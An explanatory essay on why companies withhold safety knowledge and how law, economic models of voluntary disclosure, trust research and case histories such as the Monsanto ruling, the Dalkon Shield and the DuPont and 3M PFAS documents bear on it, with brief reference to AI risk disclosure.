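# Disclosure of safety knowledge held privately by companies, from chemicals and aviation to AI

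## Terms, law and the kinds of disclosure arrangement

Companies usually learn about the dangers of their products before regulators, customers or neighbours do, because they run the tests and receive the first complaints. Disclosure of safety knowledge means passing what they learn to somebody outside the firm. Suppose a chemical maker tests a solvent it already sells by feeding it to rats for two years, and finds liver tumours in the treated animals. No statute yet obliges the company to report such a result, and nobody outside its laboratory knows about the study. The company can warn its customers, tell a government agency, publish the finding, share it with rival makers of the solvent, or keep it secret.

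Companies accumulate unreported safety results even where they have a duty to report them. Between 1991 and 1996, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran an amnesty for old results, and manufacturers handed in 11,000 unpublished studies and reports of adverse reactions, a figure cited in *Secrecy and Access in an Innovation Intensive Economy* (Lyndon, 2007).

Safety-relevant knowledge is what a company knows about how its product or process can cause harm. The solvent maker holds several kinds. The tumour counts and tissue slides are raw data. A toxicologist's memo on whether the tumours matter for people who breathe the vapour is an interpretation. The company also keeps records of incidents, such as leaks and sick workers, and perhaps of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. It may also have methods of prevention, such as a ventilation design or a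 process change that reduces the vapour.

Kinds of safety knowledge differ in how useful they are to a competitor. A rival could use a company's raw data to get its own product approved without paying for a study, and it could copy a ventilation design. A log of leaks would have little commercial value to a rival, though a plaintiff's lawyer might use it against the company. Outsiders cannot check the company's interpretation of its records without seeing the underlying counts, but they may not know how to read the counts without the interpretation.

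Public disclosure means releasing information to everyone. Confidential disclosure means sharing it with a limited group, such as a regulator, an industry body or several rival companies, whose members agree not to publish it. Selective disclosure means that a company releases its favourable findings and withholds the unfavourable ones.

### What a company may keep secret

Under *Sec. 1839* of the United States Code (2021), almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Before the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the law referred to "the public" instead of people who could profit. Reverse engineering and independent discovery remain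 lawful, so the solvent maker would have no trade secret claim against a university laboratory that repeated the rat study and published it.

*An Environmental FOIA*, a note in the *California Law Review*, explains that owners do not register trade secrets and that protection lasts as long as the information stays secret. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a commentary for federal juries, excludes an employee's personal skills and abilities from what an employer can claim. A safety engineer who changes jobs can therefore keep using a general skill in preventing accidents, but not the old employer's secret procedure.

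The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) governs trade secrets in Europe. ACC Docket's *Preparing for Life Under the New US and European Trade Secret Laws* describes both the US and European regimes as protecting information that firms keep confidential and that is valuable because it is confidential, whether or not it is new. The European right is weaker in form. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the Directive does not define trade secrets as intellectual property and confers no exclusive right, only remedies against unlawful acquisition, use or disclosure.

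Under Article 5 of the Directive, courts must also dismiss a claim against someone who revealed "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest. Separate exceptions cover freedom of expression, including the media's, and workers who inform their representatives. *Trade secrets* (2016), issued jointly by the German industry federation BDI and the employers' body BDA, called the protection of informants "unduly strong".

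The exception may give the solvent maker's staff little protection. The company has broken no reporting law, so an employee who leaked the rat study and relied on the exception would have to persuade a court that withholding the study was misconduct or wrongdoing. The American Act of 2016 would probably help even less, because its immunity covers people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

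### What a regulator may keep secret

Companies give government agencies some information that the agencies must not publish. This is called confidential business information, a category that includes trade secrets but is broader. The main US statutes on chemicals, pesticides and water pollution all let companies claim this protection for at least some of what they submit. In pesticide law, according to *An Environmental FOIA*, a company has to support its claim only when the rules or the agency require it, and EPA, which is short of staff and money, mostly reviews claims when an outsider asks for the documents. Officials also have a personal reason to be cautious, because a federal employee who improperly reveals a trade secret commits a crime.

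The Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to request federal agency records, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. *An Environmental FOIA* argues that agencies overuse this exemption, partly to avoid fights with the companies that supplied the records, and that recent court decisions have widened it. An earlier ruling on confidential nuclear reports had already widened it for information that companies volunteer.

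The same note describes a 2014 fire at an oil well site in Clarington, Ohio, that set off thirty explosions and sent thousands of gallons of chemicals into a creek that feeds the Ohio River. Halliburton, the oil-services company working there, gave firefighters a partial list of the chemicals a few days later. It left out the ones it considered proprietary, which Ohio law allowed. The note is advocacy and the fire is its most vivid example, but withholding ingredients was common. In 2015 at least 70 percent of the disclosures on FracFocus, a website where drillers report the chemicals they inject, withheld one or more ingredients as confidential. Ten states let operators withhold them even from doctors treating exposed patients.

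International trade law leaves governments some room to disclose companies' test data. States must protect certain data that companies give to regulators from disclosure, "except where necessary to protect the public", according to the text reprinted in Open Casebook's *Legal framework*.

### Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984), whether safety data still belong to a company once a regulator has them depends on what the government had promised.

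Monsanto, a Missouri chemical company, had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted to EPA to register its pesticides, as it had to do before selling them, and it guarded the data closely. In 1978 Congress changed the pesticide statute in two ways that the company opposed. EPA could now use one company's data in judging a rival's application, subject to periods of exclusive use and compensation. It could also release test results and other information on a pesticide's effects to the public, even if that revealed a trade secret. EPA still could not disclose manufacturing or quality-control processes unless the head of the agency found that disclosure was necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk. Congress thus allowed EPA to disclose raw data and interpretations, but companies could still keep some methods of prevention secret if they were part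 of the manufacturing process.

Monsanto sued, arguing that both changes violated the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The trial court agreed and prohibited EPA from applying the changes.

The Supreme Court accepted the premise. Trade secrets that state law treats as property are property under the Fifth Amendment too, Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for the majority. Whether the government had *taken* that property turned on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed the data over, and that varied with the date:

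- Before 22 October 1972 the statute was silent on the disclosure of health and safety data. Without an express promise, a company in an industry under heavy regulation could not count on secrecy, so publication would take nothing from it.
- From that date until 30 September 1978 the statute let companies mark data as trade secrets and forbade EPA to publish them. Disclosing those data could be a taking, and the government might have to pay.
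- After September 1978 Monsanto knew that EPA could publish. It submitted data anyway, in exchange for the right to sell, and the Court saw a bargain there and no taking.

The Court would not block disclosure even for the middle years, but Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards. The trial judge had also thought publication pointless, because EPA's approval and the product label gave the public all the assurance it needed. Blackmun replied that it was up to Congress to decide how much to disclose, and added that publication could act as a check on EPA and help people judge risks specific to their own use of a product.

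Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented on the data submitted before 1972. In those years a general statute already imposed criminal penalties on officials who revealed trade secrets. She could not see why a company should rely on that statute less than on the 1972 provision, which carried no penalty unless the official intended to defraud. This is a good objection. The majority replied that a regulated industry should expect the rules to change, but that reasoning seems to apply to the years after 1972 as well.

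The most useful passage for safety knowledge is a footnote, in which the Court explained that a trade secret is valuable because it gives its owner an edge over competitors. If publication reveals a pesticide's harmful side effects and sales fall, the product has become worth less to consumers, and that loss "cannot constitute the taking of a trade secret". In the solvent example, the company might therefore be owed compensation if rivals used its study to win approval for their own products, but not for sales lost because customers learned about the tumours.

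Lyndon similarly identifies two legitimate interests in safety data, assessing risk and protecting commercial value, and a third that she calls "camouflage", the wish to avoid scrutiny. Keeping a single document secret can both protect commercial value and avoid scrutiny, and outsiders cannot tell which motive lies behind a secrecy claim. She argues that courts and agencies that weigh these interests case by case tend to favour the party with the more immediate and better-financed stake, usually the company. She would make disclosure the rule and allow only narrow, time-limited exceptions for innovations. Drilling companies object that without secrecy they would lose what they invest in better fluids and have no reason to invest again. Their argument has some weight for formulas and processes, but much less for the finding that a fluid is toxic.

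The Supreme Court has not heard another case on the taking of a trade secret since *Monsanto* in 1984, though it still cites that decision with approval, as Musser (2026) notes in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*. A court has struck down a whole statute on this ground only once. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court threw out a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their formulas without compensation, though the two judges in the majority disagreed on the reasons.

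Musk's AI company xAI is now trying the argument against a California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law. The company had described the industry in general terms and had not identified specific secrets of its own, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later, Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, observes that "nuts and bolts" details are easier to defend as trade secrets than summaries are. A law that requires more detail is therefore at greater risk in court. Musser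 concludes from Monsanto that a law should avoid promising secrecy for what companies submit and should give them a way to claim compensation without a constitutional lawsuit. Some scholars doubt that avoiding a promise of secrecy is enough, because they think the government may not make a licence conditional on giving up property. Still, a legislature that does promise secrecy may have to pay compensation if it later changes its mind.

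### Questions to ask of any arrangement

Disclosure arrangements differ in who must disclose, what they must disclose, who receives it and how soon. A rule that covers test results may leave out near misses, and a rule for manufacturers may leave out firms that import or use the product. The Ohio firefighters needed the list of chemicals while the site was burning. Many laws therefore require an incident report, a notice to an authority or industry body that something dangerous has happened, within a fixed number of hours or days.

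Disclosure arrangements also differ in who checks the reports. If nobody compares a report with the company's own files, the company can leave things out at little risk, and an agency that seldom examines confidentiality claims will receive many of them. The last difference is in how the discloser is protected. A company may want an assurance that its report will not be used as evidence in a lawsuit or reach a competitor. A whistleblower (an employee who reports danger or wrongdoing to an authority or the public without the employer's consent) needs protection against dismissal and trade secret claims.

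Most arrangements belong to one of the types below or combine several of them.

| Arrangement | How it works | Who learns of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Public register | Companies file specified facts and an agency publishes them | Everyone |
| Duty to report to a regulator | Companies send test results or incident reports to an agency, often by a deadline | Officials, and the public where no exemption applies |
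| Confidential industry pool | Rival companies share incidents and remedies through a common body and agree not to publish | Members of the pool |
| Outside audit | An independent evaluator tests the product or inspects the company and reports its own findings | The company, and whoever else has a right to the report |
| Employee disclosure | A whistleblower reports without the employer's consent | The authority or the public, depending on whom the employee tells |

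## Why companies keep safety knowledge private, and how that affects public judgement of risk

The law often lets a company keep a bad test result secret. In theory, though, secrecy should not help the company much. If buyers know a seller has tested its product and withheld the results, they can assume the results are bad. A seller whose results are better than buyers assume then has a reason to publish them. Economists call this the unravelling argument.

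*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses a box of apples to illustrate what buyers should infer when a seller withholds information. The box holds at most 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. He is not allowed to lie, but he can say as little as he likes. If he says that the box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty.

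The economist Paul Milgrom published a similar argument in the same year. As CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarises it, the firm with the most favourable information discloses first. The audience then thinks less of the firms that are still silent, so the firm with the second-best information discloses too, and eventually every firm does.

### Who stays silent

Suppose many firms sell similar products, and the expected harm from each product is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost. Buyers pay one unit less for every unit of harm they expect.

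At first, buyers assume that a silent firm is of average danger, 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Every firm below 50 can then raise its price by publishing. The firms that stay silent lie between 50 and 100 and average 75. Once buyers realise this, firms between 50 and 75 publish too. The average among silent firms rises to 87.5, then to 93.75, and so on towards 100, until only the most dangerous firm has nothing to gain from publishing.

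If markets worked like this, a ban on lying would be enough, without a law requiring disclosure. Grossman found that even a monopolist would volunteer the truth, but he assumed that sellers can state the facts cheaply, that somebody can check them cheaply afterwards, and that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. A diamond's weight is easy to state and check, but Grossman noted that a patient might need years of medical training to follow a doctor's research on ulcers, and a two-year rat study is more like that research.

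Grossman thought that warranties could take the place of disclosure where sellers cannot prove quality directly, since buyers would distrust a seller who refused to guarantee a product against breakdown. This may work for a car, but it would work badly for the solvent in the earlier example, because a cancer can appear decades after exposure and the patient may never learn what caused it.

Disclosure may also cost the firm something, for instance because rivals learn from what it publishes. Put that cost at 10. A firm now publishes only if its harm plus 10 is less than the average harm among silent firms. Let t be the level of harm at which a firm does equally well either way. Silent firms lie between t and 100, so their average is (t + 100)/2, and

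t + 10 = (t + 100)/2, which gives t = 80.

Firms above 80 stay silent, and buyers treat all of them as 90. If the cost is 30 instead of 10, t is 40, so 60 percent of firms stay silent and buyers treat all of them as 70. At a cost of 50 or more, no firm publishes. Buyers judge the average risk of silent firms correctly but misjudge nearly every individual one. When the cost is 30, a firm at 45 loses sales because it looks more dangerous than it is, while a firm at 95 keeps sales it would lose if buyers knew its actual risk.

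Firms may also stay silent if some of them have nothing to disclose. The economist Ronald Dye modelled this in 1985, and Polinsky and Shavell used a similar idea to study dangerous products in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010). Suppose disclosure is again free, but half of all firms have never tested their products and do not know their own figure, and buyers cannot tell which firms these are.

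Take 200 firms, 100 of them informed and 100 uninformed. If buyers start by treating silent firms as 50, the 50 informed firms below that level publish. That leaves 50 informed firms with an average of 75 and 100 uninformed firms with an average of 50, so the average among all silent firms is 58.3. Informed firms between 50 and 58.3 now publish as well, which raises the average only slightly, to about 58.6, and there the process stops. The exact stopping point is the level t that equals the average harm among silent firms:

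t = [100 × 50 + (100 − t) × (100 + t)/2] / (200 − t)

This simplifies to t² − 400t + 20,000 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 100 is about 58.6. An informed firm at 95 therefore looks like a firm at 58.6, while untested firms, which average 50, look worse than they are. Polinsky and Shavell write that firms with bad results can "ride on the coattails" of firms with no results.

A company that has not run safety tests would like to prove that it has no results to hide, but an outside auditor can hardly certify that a company does not know something. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that a government has a better chance of finding out what a company knows, because it can subpoena documents and compel people to testify under oath.

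More generally, if a share p of all firms is uninformed, informed firms stay silent above 100/(1 + √p). A few uninformed firms are enough to give cover to many others:

| Firms that do not know their own risk | Informed firms stay silent above | Silent firms that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.9 | 90% |
| 10% | 76.0 | 68% |
| 25% | 66.7 | 50% |
| 50% | 58.6 | 29% |

Some buyers may not consider what a firm's silence implies. If a quarter of buyers always assume a silent firm has average risk, and the price follows the average belief among all buyers, then firms with risk above 80 can stay silent even though disclosure is free and every firm knows its own risk.

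Buyers can respond to a company's silence by refusing to buy, but people who live near its factory cannot, and these models leave them out. In *Commons Ignorance*, an article on missing environmental data, the law professor Wagner (2004) gives the example of Union Carbide's plant at Bhopal in India. The company understood the risk of a gas leak there better than anybody else and had advance notice of the 1984 leak, but it waited more than an hour after the gas escaped to notify the surrounding neighbourhood.

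Companies are often silent about AI risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. They estimate that 62 percent of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledged none. Even in industries that experts had judged extremely vulnerable to a particular risk, most companies did not mention it. Outsiders cannot tell whether a silent company is managing the risk carefully and keeping quiet to protect a competitive advantage, or has never examined the risk.

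Companies that acknowledged risks were selective about which ones. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination, but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The sample excludes several leading developers because they were not publicly listed. Acknowledging a risk is much easier than publishing test results, so these figures probably understate how much companies keep private.

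### What a company can lose by disclosing

The worked example assigned a number to the cost of disclosure. Part of that cost comes from rivals, who can use a published safety finding without having paid for it. Wagner describes a company that develops a better way to detect nerve damage from toxic products. The company pays for all the research but receives only part of the benefit, because other firms can use the method too. She adds, however, that publishing such research rarely gives competitors an advantage, and that the company can go on using the finding as before. Free use by rivals therefore better explains why companies do too little safety research than why they hide results they already have.

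Rivals may also know more than companies admit. ChemSec's *Industry argues secrecy in chemical production for competitiveness, but competitors already know* (2023) quotes Greg Porta, a director at the Saudi petrochemical company Sabic, as saying that the firm already knew its competitors' facilities, products and production volumes. He saw little point in calling such facts confidential. His remark does not show that rivals know each other's formulas or test results. ChemSec, which campaigns for stricter rules on chemicals, found that only seven of the 50 large chemical companies it ranks disclose which hazardous chemicals they produce worldwide.

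Lawsuits are a stronger motive for hiding test results. A person who sues over an injury usually has to prove that the product caused it, and a study in the manufacturer's own files may be the best evidence. A.H. Robins, which made the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, went bankrupt under the claims of women it had injured. A Kansas court awarded punitive damages against the company on evidence that it had commissioned studies and dropped or concealed them when the results were unfavourable. It had also burned hundreds of documents. Hiding the studies made the company's position worse, but only because the plaintiffs found out.

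Companies that settle such cases often make silence a condition. Lyndon lists these settlements alongside other legal methods of concealment, such as broad confidentiality clauses in employment contracts and court orders that seal evidence. In a lawsuit against IBM, one such order prevented a medical journal from publishing an analysis of health data revealed in the case.

In Wagner's view, a company that reports a danger to a regulator is more likely to receive a fine or a new restriction than a reward. In *The “Transparency for Safety” Triangle*, Lindhout and Reniers (2022) review 98 sources on the exchange of safety information. They mention the fear that authorities will withdraw a licence to operate, and hospitals' reluctance to report harm from treatment because it could damage their reputation. Investors may also sell a company's shares after bad news about its emissions, and rivals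 that want to share information may worry about antitrust law.

Wagner expects companies to spend on secrecy in proportion to these losses. If a company expects to lose a certain amount once the public learns about a hazard, it can rationally spend up to that amount obstructing outside research or casting doubt on the results. Delay benefits the company even if the facts eventually come out.

### Deliberate ignorance

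A company can avoid most of these costs by not testing. It then has nothing to report or conceal, and its files contain nothing that would help a plaintiff.

Wagner, drawing on earlier work by Lyndon, argues that testing for long-term harm is a poor investment for companies. It is expensive, and customers seldom pay more for a safety claim they cannot check or compare. A good result is always provisional, because it shows only that the product did not cause a few kinds of harm in one setting, such as cancer in rats that ate it, whereas a bad result continues to count against the product even though scientists may disagree about what it means for people. Drugs are tested far more than most products, yet one study Wagner cites found that, within 25 years of use, 20 percent of new drugs proved to have serious or life-threatening adverse effects that were unknown or undisclosed at approval.

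The Dalkon Shield case involved ignorance as well as concealment. Staff at Robins complained about the lack of testing. One manager warned that the device's string had never been formally tested for stability. After the product had been on sale for nearly three years, another wrote that it was "about time" somebody collected data on how the womb affected it. A California appeals court found substantial evidence that the company had consciously decided not to test.

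Tampon makers behaved similarly. In 1980 the US Centers for Disease Control linked toxic shock syndrome, a sometimes fatal illness, to tampon use and asked manufacturers for their safety research, but received almost none. The agency's second study identified the bacterium responsible within about a month. Johnson & Johnson had received 150 of the more serious complaints between 1975 and 1980, yet a court found that, up to the time of the trial, the company had not studied whether tampons were related to vaginal infection. The companies might not have identified the bacterium as quickly as the agency, which had an epidemic to investigate, but they could still have looked for a cause.

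Ignorance can also hurt a company whose product is safe. Merrell Dow did little testing of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and at first lost lawsuits that blamed it for birth defects. Later research found that the drug caused such defects extremely rarely, if at all. Better early studies might have saved the company a great deal of trouble.

A duty to disclose can give firms more reason not to test. In the earlier example, half of the firms have not tested their products, disclosure is voluntary, and buyers assume a harm of 58.6 for every silent firm. A firm that tests and finds a harm of 20 can publish the result and lower the harm buyers assume by 38.6. If it finds a harm of 90, it stays silent and loses only the price of the test. Averaged over every possible result, the test is worth about 17.2 to the firm.

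Now suppose the law requires firms to publish whatever they find, and the government can enforce this. Buyers know that a silent firm has not tested, so they treat it as 50. A firm that tests will also end up at 50 on average, because it has to publish bad results along with good ones. The test is worth nothing to the firm, so the firm will not pay for it. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, firms can adjust their prices and output in response to the results, so a test keeps some value under mandatory disclosure, but always less than under voluntary disclosure.

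Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives buyers the bad news that firms would otherwise hide, and it stops buyers from suspecting firms that really don't know about a risk. Voluntary disclosure leads to more testing, and some of the extra tests produce good news that firms publish. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple way to tell when one effect outweighs the other.

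This is a serious objection to disclosure laws, but under voluntary disclosure the public hears only the reassuring results of the additional tests, much as doctors hear less about drug trials that went badly. However, firms in the model cannot redesign a product after a bad result. If real firms often do, additional testing has a benefit that the model omits, which makes the case for voluntary disclosure somewhat stronger.

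A government can avoid the dilemma by requiring tests as well as disclosure, as US law does for pesticides. Polinsky and Shavell agree that disclosure should be mandatory when testing is, but they doubt that regulators know enough to order all the right tests. For example, American bicycle makers have to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers have to test how well a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic.

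Another possible solution is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes no matter how careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell reason that buyers who can count on full compensation do not need to know the risk, because the company bears the cost and includes it in the price. Where customers can protect themselves, for instance by taking a drug only with meals, the company has a reason to disclose risks, because careful customers will cost it less in compensation. But victims must be able to show what injured them, and they often cannot when the harm is slow and invisible. Those are the harms that companies have the least reason to study. A negligence rule does not change the earlier conclusions, because in the model companies take the care that the law demands and then owe nothing.

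### The case for secrecy

Companies also have honest reasons for secrecy. One is the drilling companies' argument that firms will not pay for research if rivals can copy the results. That argument would justify keeping secret a process that the solvent maker had developed to halve the vapour its workers breathe, but not the finding that the vapour causes tumours.

Permanent secrecy is hard to justify even for the process, because workers at plants without it go on breathing the vapour. The company could license the process, or the law could give the company a few years of exclusive use. The periods of exclusive use and compensation in US pesticide law are a precedent, although they apply to test data.

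Secrecy can also prevent harm directly. A detailed map of a plant's chemical tanks would help a saboteur, and a description of an unrepaired software flaw would help a criminal break in. Companies should share such information with the people who can act on it before telling everybody else. As Wagner notes, US emergency planning law requires hazardous facilities to work with local emergency officials on plans that show where dangerous substances are and what they can do. A software company can tell its customers how to protect themselves and publish the details after it has repaired the flaw. When a weakness cannot be repaired, a company can still reveal that it exists and how serious it is without explaining how to exploit it.

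A third worry is that the public will misread what companies publish. Most screening tests for toxic chemicals are designed to catch anything suspicious, so they produce false alarms. A company that runs 20 such tests and publishes all the results may look more dangerous than a rival that has run none. More disclosure does not necessarily help. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that environmental disclosure laws often produce too much of the wrong information and fail to change anybody's behaviour.

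That is a good reason to control how companies disclose their results, but a poor reason to withhold them. If every company has to run the same tests and report them in the same format, a careful company no longer looks riskier just because it tested and disclosed more. Saeri and colleagues recommend something similar for AI, with a standard set of risks for all companies and additional ones that depend on a company's industry and its role in developing or using AI. A company can also publish its interpretation with the raw counts, so that specialists can check the interpretation against them. Secrecy did not protect Merrell Dow from misjudgement, and the company had few studies with which to answer its accusers.

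The argument for privacy that is hardest to answer is that people write more candidly when they don't expect publication. The Robins employees who complained about the lack of testing wrote frankly, and their memos later became evidence of what the company had known. A lawyer who studied that case might well advise other companies' engineers to put less in writing. The philosopher O'Neill (2002) argues in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, that people who expect everything they write to become public "may massage the truth". Employers who expect publication write bland references, and public reports play down sensitive matters. If engineers stop writing down their doubts, their managers are less likely to hear about a fault in time to correct it.

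One solution is to publish the facts of an incident and keep the internal discussion confidential. The public would learn, for example, that a valve failed and two workers fell ill, while the engineers' argument about who should have noticed would stay inside the company or go only to a regulator. But companies will be tempted to classify awkward facts as discussion, so somebody outside has to be able to check. Lindhout and Reniers propose a "safety information broker" between organisations, authorities and the public. A broker could receive frank reports and pass on the lessons, provided that companies trust it to protect confidential material and the public trusts it not to withhold too much.

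### Disclosure and trust

Companies often fear that admitting a danger will reduce public trust, while advocates of transparency often promise that it will increase trust. The psychologist Paul Slovic examined how news affects trust in a nuclear power plant's management in a survey archived as *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998). People read 45 hypothetical news items about the plant and said whether each would increase or decrease their trust, and by how much, if it were the only news they had received.

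Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, reported that bad news reduced trust much more than good news increased it. Items about falsified records or officials who lied greatly reduced trust, while items about careful employee training or regular public hearings raised it only a little. The only item that raised trust substantially was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to close a plant. Slovic saw public distrust as a side effect of a participatory democracy in which social and technological changes steadily destroy trust, rather than as a result of ignorance or irrationality.

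These results give a company reasons both to hide an accident and to disclose it. If it admits the accident, it will lose trust that good news cannot easily restore, but people who discover a cover-up will trust it even less. Which reason is stronger depends on how likely the company thinks it is to be found out. Survey respondents were also judging an imaginary plant, and they might react differently to one that supplies their own electricity and jobs.

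O'Neill makes a similar criticism of opinion polls, in which people say they distrust institutions they still use. Her main argument is that deception damages trust, and that secrecy does so only when it supports deception. Patients, for example, trust doctors who keep their records confidential. Publishing large amounts of information does little to expose a liar, and it may make the important facts harder to find. O'Neill also points out that reported trust fell in the same years that British institutions became more open. This is weak evidence because many other things changed in those years, and because O'Neill herself doubts the polls.

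Onora O'Neill thinks that people place trust well when they can trace a claim to its source and check it. Those who cannot do this need independent judges with enough time and experience to assess the evidence, which she calls "intelligent accountability". Slovic's local board fits this description fairly well, because it could inspect the plant for the people living nearby and act on what it found, while at a public hearing they mostly just listen.

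Most of the newer experiments concern people who admit to using AI. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, apparently because others saw their work as less legitimate. Later studies found similar penalties in news, but both positive and negative effects in advertising. In one study that *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reviews, readers rated articles labelled as AI-generated less trustworthy even though they judged them accurate and fair. These findings may not carry over to a company that reports a hazard, because using AI is different from selling a dangerous product. But they suggest that honesty can put a company at a disadvantage when its competitors stay silent.

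Warnings meant to make people cautious can instead increase their trust. In an exploratory study of disclaimers on AI-generated information, *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found that some participants saw a disclaimer as a sign that the system was honest and aware of its limits, so they trusted it more. A company could therefore gain trust by admitting that its product makes mistakes, without making the product safer.

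Trust is a poor measure of whether disclosure has worked, because customers who learn that a solvent causes tumours should trust it less. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* describes the aim as calibrated trust, which for AI means trust that matches what the technology can reliably do.

*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports an experiment in which 763 people chose the vaccine message they found most trustworthy. The messages differed in how they expressed risk. If a vaccine cuts the number of people who fall ill from two in 1,000 to one in 1,000, the relative reduction is 50 percent and the absolute reduction is one in 1,000. Of the participants, 28.3 percent chose the fully transparent message, which gave both benefits and harms in absolute terms, and 29.0 percent chose a message that gave only the benefit, in relative terms. The difference was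 not statistically significant, so the experiment found no clear loss of trust when the harms were left out. Fewer participants, 19.1 percent, chose a message that gave the benefit in relative terms and the harms in absolute terms, which makes the benefit look large and the harms small.

The unravelling argument holds only if people become suspicious when a message does not mention harms, and many of these participants did not become suspicious. They resemble the buyers in the earlier example who assume that a silent firm is average.

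How experts present safety research may have some effect on how people judge it. In a preregistered experiment with 863 unvaccinated Americans, *Meta-summaries effective for improving awareness and understanding of COVID-19 vaccine safety research* compared organised summaries of vaccine safety studies with information from the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC). People who saw the summaries were more likely to say that there was more research, and that it showed the vaccines to be safer, than they had thought. They also rated the summaries as more trustworthy than the CDC's information, but the format explained less than one percent of the variation in trust.

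## PFAS: what DuPont and 3M knew

Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) are a family of more than 12,000 synthetic chemicals, many of which repel oil and water and withstand heat. Since the 1940s manufacturers have used them in non-stick pans, stain-resistant fabrics, food packaging and firefighting foam. They hardly break down in the environment or the body, which is why newspapers call them "forever chemicals". People take them in through drinking water, household dust and food.

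Much of the research concerns one of them, PFOA, which the companies called C8. 3M, the Minnesota maker of Scotchgard fabric protector, manufactured PFOA, and the chemical company DuPont used it to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. The plant released PFOA into the air and the Ohio River, and the chemical reached the drinking water of towns in West Virginia and Ohio. Buyers can respond to a company's silence by paying less for its product, but residents of these towns could not respond to DuPont's silence that way.

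### The documents

Much of the evidence about what the companies knew comes from lawsuits. Robert Bilott, a lawyer who sued DuPont, obtained internal papers through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Some of them later went to an archive at the University of California, San Francisco, that grew out of the tobacco industry's court-ordered document releases.

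For *The Devil they Knew* (2023), Gaber, Bero and Woodruff read all 39 documents in the PFAS collection, which date from 1961 to 2006. To establish what the public could have known, they searched a medical database for papers on PFAS toxicity up to 2002 and found 595, only 66 of them from before 1980. They then checked each company document against six strategies that earlier researchers had found in tobacco and other industries.

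The documents contained evidence that the companies had steered research questions, suppressed unfavourable results, distorted public discussion and influenced safety standards. Gaber and colleagues found no evidence in the archive that the companies had paid for favourable research or sent favourable results straight to policymakers, two other methods on the list of tobacco industry strategies. They concluded that the PFAS makers relied more on "the production of silence" than on "the manufacture of doubt".

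The comparison with tobacco is therefore only partly apt, and the collection of 39 documents is too small to settle it. A plaintiff's lawyer gathered the documents to win cases, so they can prove that somebody at DuPont wrote a particular memo, but not how typical the memo was. The collection could also easily omit a programme of sponsored research. Gaber and colleagues themselves cite a 1996 study, paid for by 3M, that found no clinical liver disease in exposed workers.

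### What the companies found and what they told others

The table below combines these documents with the allegations that EPA (2004) made when it took action against DuPont.

| Date | What the companies found | What outsiders and employees heard |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Teflon dispersing agents enlarged rats' livers at low doses, and DuPont's chief of toxicology advised handling them "with extreme care" | Medical journals discussed illness from heated Teflon, but not this study |
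| 1970 | DuPont's Haskell Laboratory had found C8 "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested" | Published research on PFAS remained scarce |
| 1978–79 | 60 percent of 31 exposed workers had borderline high liver tests, and two dogs died after a single dose of a PFOA salt | DuPont published neither result |
| 1980 | 3M found fluorochemicals in its workers' blood | 3M's medical director published the finding and reported no ill effects. A memo shared by the two companies likened C8's toxicity to that of table salt |
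| 1981 | 3M found eye defects in the fetuses of exposed rats, and two babies of DuPont workers had birth defects | DuPont told employees it knew of no birth defects caused by C8 at the company, and did not inform EPA |
| Mid-1980s to 1991 | DuPont detected C8 in public water supplies, eventually above its own guideline for the community | A draft press release in 1991 denied any known ill effects at the levels detected |
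| 1990–94 | C8 caused testicular tumours in rats, and a 3M plant reported a possible increase in prostate cancer | Published animal studies had by now reported liver damage and tumours too |
| 1997 | DuPont held toxicological information that EPA had requested under a permit | EPA received only part of it |
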